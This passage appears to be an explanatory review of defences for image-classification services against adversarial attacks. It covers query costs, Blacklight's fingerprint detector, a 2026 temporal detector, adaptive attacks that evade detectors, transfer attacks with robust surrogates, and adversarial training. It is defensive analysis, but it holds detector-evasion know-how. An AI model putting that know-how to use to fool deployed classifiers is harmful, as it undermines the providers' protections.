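The cost of an adversarial image is the price per query times the average number of queries per attempt, divided by the success rate. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, report that HopSkipJump needs 20,000 to 24,000 queries to produce one adversarial image against an undefended service. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the price Guo and colleagues gave for Google's service in 2019, that image would cost $30 to $36. Boundary Attack, with 30,000 to 35,000 queries, would cost $45 to $53. If the price has changed since 2019, these costs change in proportion.

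Such prices would hardly deter someone who wants to alter a single picture, though they would deter someone who wants to alter thousands. They also do little to protect a service that returns scores, because the median Square Attack on ResNet-50 took 11 queries, which would cost less than two cents.

Capping queries per account also slows attackers. At 1,000 queries a day per account, a HopSkipJump attack would take about three weeks with one account or two days with ten. Panebianco and colleagues add that a firewall may flag a sudden burst of queries.

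Both measures favour transfer attacks, which need only the final upload for each picture once the attacker has a surrogate.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Query attacks send many nearly identical pictures, which most customers rarely do. A provider can therefore look for groups of similar queries. This is called stateful detection because the service has to keep a record of earlier queries. Comparing whole pictures is too slow. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) reports that comparing one picture with a million others took a server 23 minutes, so its detector compares short fingerprints of them instead.

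1. Round every pixel value coarsely, so that very small changes disappear.
2. Put the values in one long row and slide a window along it. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels and a window of 20 values, this gives 3,053 overlapping pieces.
3. Convert each piece into a number with a hash function, which gives identical pieces the same number and different pieces unrelated ones. The calculation includes a secret value, so outsiders can't predict the numbers.
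4. Keep the 50 highest numbers as the picture's fingerprint.
5. Flag the picture if its fingerprint shares more than a set number of entries, such as 25, with any stored fingerprint.

If two pictures differ in D of their N pieces, their fingerprints share about 50 · (1 − D/N) entries. Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 pieces, so nearly all 50 entries still match. The fingerprints of two unrelated photographs share hardly any entries. Lowering the threshold for matching entries catches more attacks but also flags more honest customers.

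Blacklight detected all five attacks in its tests, most of them after two to six queries. Boundary Attack starts from a different picture, so detecting it took more queries, but fewer than 40 on average. When the service rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

The detector Blacklight compares each query with those from all accounts. Li and colleagues assumed that an attacker has many accounts and switches to a new one after a ban. An earlier detector caught only a small share of an attack's queries, and attackers who kept switching accounts still succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. When an alarm is false, rejecting a single query does less harm than banning the account.

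### False alarms and the 2026 detector

Some honest customers also send similar pictures, such as a business whose security camera may upload hundreds of stills of the same car park. Lee and colleagues distinguish these from attacks by how the model's scores change over time. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the model's confidence in the original class tends to drift. They expect no such trend in camera stills.

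Their detector first groups similar queries using a partly random comparison. Once a group has 15 images, the detector runs a statistical test called the Ljung–Box test to check whether each confidence score is related to the ones before it. The provider can do this even if customers see only labels, because the model computes the scores anyway.

Lee and colleagues mixed attack queries with 5,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures and 2,000 camera stills. The table gives averages for five attacks.

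| Detector | Attack queries caught | Honest queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues' detector | 100% | 6% |

The new detector flagged at most 9% of legitimate queries in each of the five tests. Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the camera stills, which made up 29% of the legitimate pictures. A service that receives few sequences of camera stills should have fewer false alarms.

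Even a 6% false-alarm rate would be high for a large service. Out of a million legitimate queries and 1,000 attack queries, the detector would flag 60,000 legitimate ones, so even if it caught every attack query, only about one alarm in 61 would be correct. It raised no false alarms in a separate test on 300 legitimate sequences of 50 pictures each, so it may work better for judging a customer's whole sequence of queries than for rejecting single ones.

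The detector is also slower than Blacklight. It needs at least 15 similar pictures to detect an attack, and on ImageNet it took an average of 45 queries. More than half of the Square Attacks on an undefended ResNet-50 would have succeeded by the fifteenth query.

### Attackers who adapt

Li and colleagues reported that Blacklight withstood several attempts to evade it, but later attacks have succeeded. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight never detected a randomized version of DPAttack, their label-only attack. In Lee and colleagues' tests on 20 ImageNet pictures, an adaptive version of HopSkipJump succeeded against Blacklight on 35% of the pictures, and an adaptive Boundary Attack succeeded on 55%.

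Even a detector that attackers can evade makes attacks more expensive. The successful HopSkipJump attacks took an average of 23,075 queries. If every failed attack used the full 50,000, an attacker would need about 116,000 queries per success. At the 2019 price, those queries would cost $174, compared with about $33 without a detector.

Neither adaptive attack succeeded against the new detector, but both used a method designed to beat earlier detectors. Nobody has yet published an attack designed specifically for this one, and Blacklight's history is a reason to wait for such a test before relying on the result.

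### What a single upload reveals

In a transfer attack, the attacker does all the trial and error on their own computer, so the service receives one altered picture and has no similar earlier query to compare it with. Model extraction can also be hard to detect. Chen's 200,000 bird photographs show different birds in different places, so few of their fingerprints would match. An attacker who trains a surrogate on small variations of a few starting pictures should be easier to detect.

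Li and colleagues left surrogate attacks to other defences, partly because those attacks had low success rates at the time. Surrogate attacks now transfer much better, at least between models trained on the same data.

A provider can still examine or alter a single picture. Panebianco and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish adversarial examples from unaltered pictures by their frequency patterns. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.96 on Square Attack, but only 0.63 on SimBA and 0.50 on the researchers' own attack, ECLIPSE, which smooths its changes.

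Compressing uploads as JPEG files removes some fine changes. In the same study, only 1% to 19% of adversarial examples, depending on the attack, kept nearly all their effect after compression. The attackers had made these examples using a model that did not compress images. If a service compresses every upload, it also compresses an interactive attacker's queries, so the attack can adjust. Compression is therefore likely to hurt transfer attacks more than interactive ones.

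### Adversarial training

A provider can also make the model itself harder to fool. Adversarial training replaces ordinary training pictures with adversarial examples made against the current version of the model. If θ stands for the weights and L for the loss, training looks for

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner maximum is the worst change within the limit, and the outer minimum is taken over the weights, which are adjusted to withstand that change. Training this way moves the model's decision boundaries, so it can hinder every kind of attack, including transfer attacks.

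*RobustBlack* tested black-box attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet models, using 5,000 pictures and changing each pixel value by at most 4/255. The attacks included LGV, a transfer attack, and TREMBA and BASES, which combine surrogates with queries. The surrogates were ordinary ImageNet models. For comparison, the paper also includes AutoAttack, which has full access to the target model's weights.

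| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 79.0% | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| LGV | 90.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| BASES | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| AutoAttack | not given | 43.8% | 26.0% |

Adversarial training almost eliminated the success of surrogate-based attacks and cut Square Attack's success by about four fifths. But the protection depends on the perturbation limit. At a limit of 16/255 and with twice as many queries, Square Attack succeeded on 79% of pictures against the robust ResNet-50.

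One defence in the study combined a robust model with an ordinary one to keep more accuracy on unaltered pictures. It ranked second against AutoAttack, yet several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled models with much simpler adversarial training. This is probably because the ordinary model resembled the attackers' surrogates.

Robust models usually make more mistakes on unaltered pictures than ordinary ones. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared eight architectures with and without adversarial training. Average accuracy on unaltered pictures was 78% for the ordinary versions and 64% for the robust ones.

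### Robust models as surrogates

An attacker can also use a robust model as a surrogate. In *RobustBlack*, this raised the success rate against robust targets by 6.4 percentage points on average. The success rate of BASES against Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. The gradients of robust targets aligned better with those of robust surrogates, even when the architectures were very different.

Awad and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer from four small models to eight larger ones, using 2,000 ImageNet pictures and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The table shows the larger models' accuracy under attack, so lower numbers are better for the attacker.

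| Surrogates | Robust targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |
| No attack | 64.3% | 78.3% |

When attacks were built on robust surrogates, the robust targets lost 80% of their accuracy and the ordinary targets lost 66%. Awad and colleagues suggest that robust models rely on visible features, such as an ostrich's head and legs, which many models share, so an attack on those features should transfer widely. They warn that widespread adversarial training could give attackers better surrogates.

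Against ordinary targets, robust surrogates did better than ordinary ones in Awad and colleagues' tests but worse, by an average of 35 points, in *RobustBlack*. One likely reason is that Awad and colleagues allowed perturbations four times as large as the 4/255 limit in *RobustBlack*. A change of 4/255 may be too small to fool a strongly robust surrogate, which would leave the attacker with little to transfer. Awad and colleagues also trained their models to resist changes of only 2/255, and a slightly robust model may make a better surrogate than either an ordinary or a very robust one.

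Both studies used ImageNet models throughout. They don't show whether a robust surrogate can make up for training data that differs from the target's.

### Is secret training data a defence?

Keeping the training data secret doesn't make the service less useful to honest customers, whereas hiding scores, refusing queries and adversarial training all do. Secrecy mainly affects transfer attacks, which the other measures often fail to stop. According to Lee and colleagues, a drawback of these attacks is that they need training data that closely resembles the target's. The argument for secrecy is strongest for subjects that are poorly represented in public images, such as medical scans or private individuals' faces.

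For everyday subjects, Lee and colleagues overstate the need for matching data, since scraped pictures like those of Jalwana and colleagues, or broadly trained public models, can replace much of it. Keeping the training data secret also doesn't stop query attacks such as Square Attack, which don't use it.

Hiding other details may protect a provider more than hiding the training data. In Musso and colleagues' tests, using the wrong backbone weakened the attack far more than using a different training set, so a provider that builds on a public backbone has good reason not to name it. Not disclosing adversarial training may also help, since attackers who don't know whether the target is robust may choose the wrong kind of surrogate. But if the service lets them query it, they could find out by testing a few pictures made with each kind.

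Training data is also hard to replace if it leaks. A provider using Blacklight can change the secret value in its fingerprints every day, so a leaked value soon stops being useful to an attacker. A company whose training pictures leak would have to collect new ones and retrain the model, and the new pictures would probably show much the same things.
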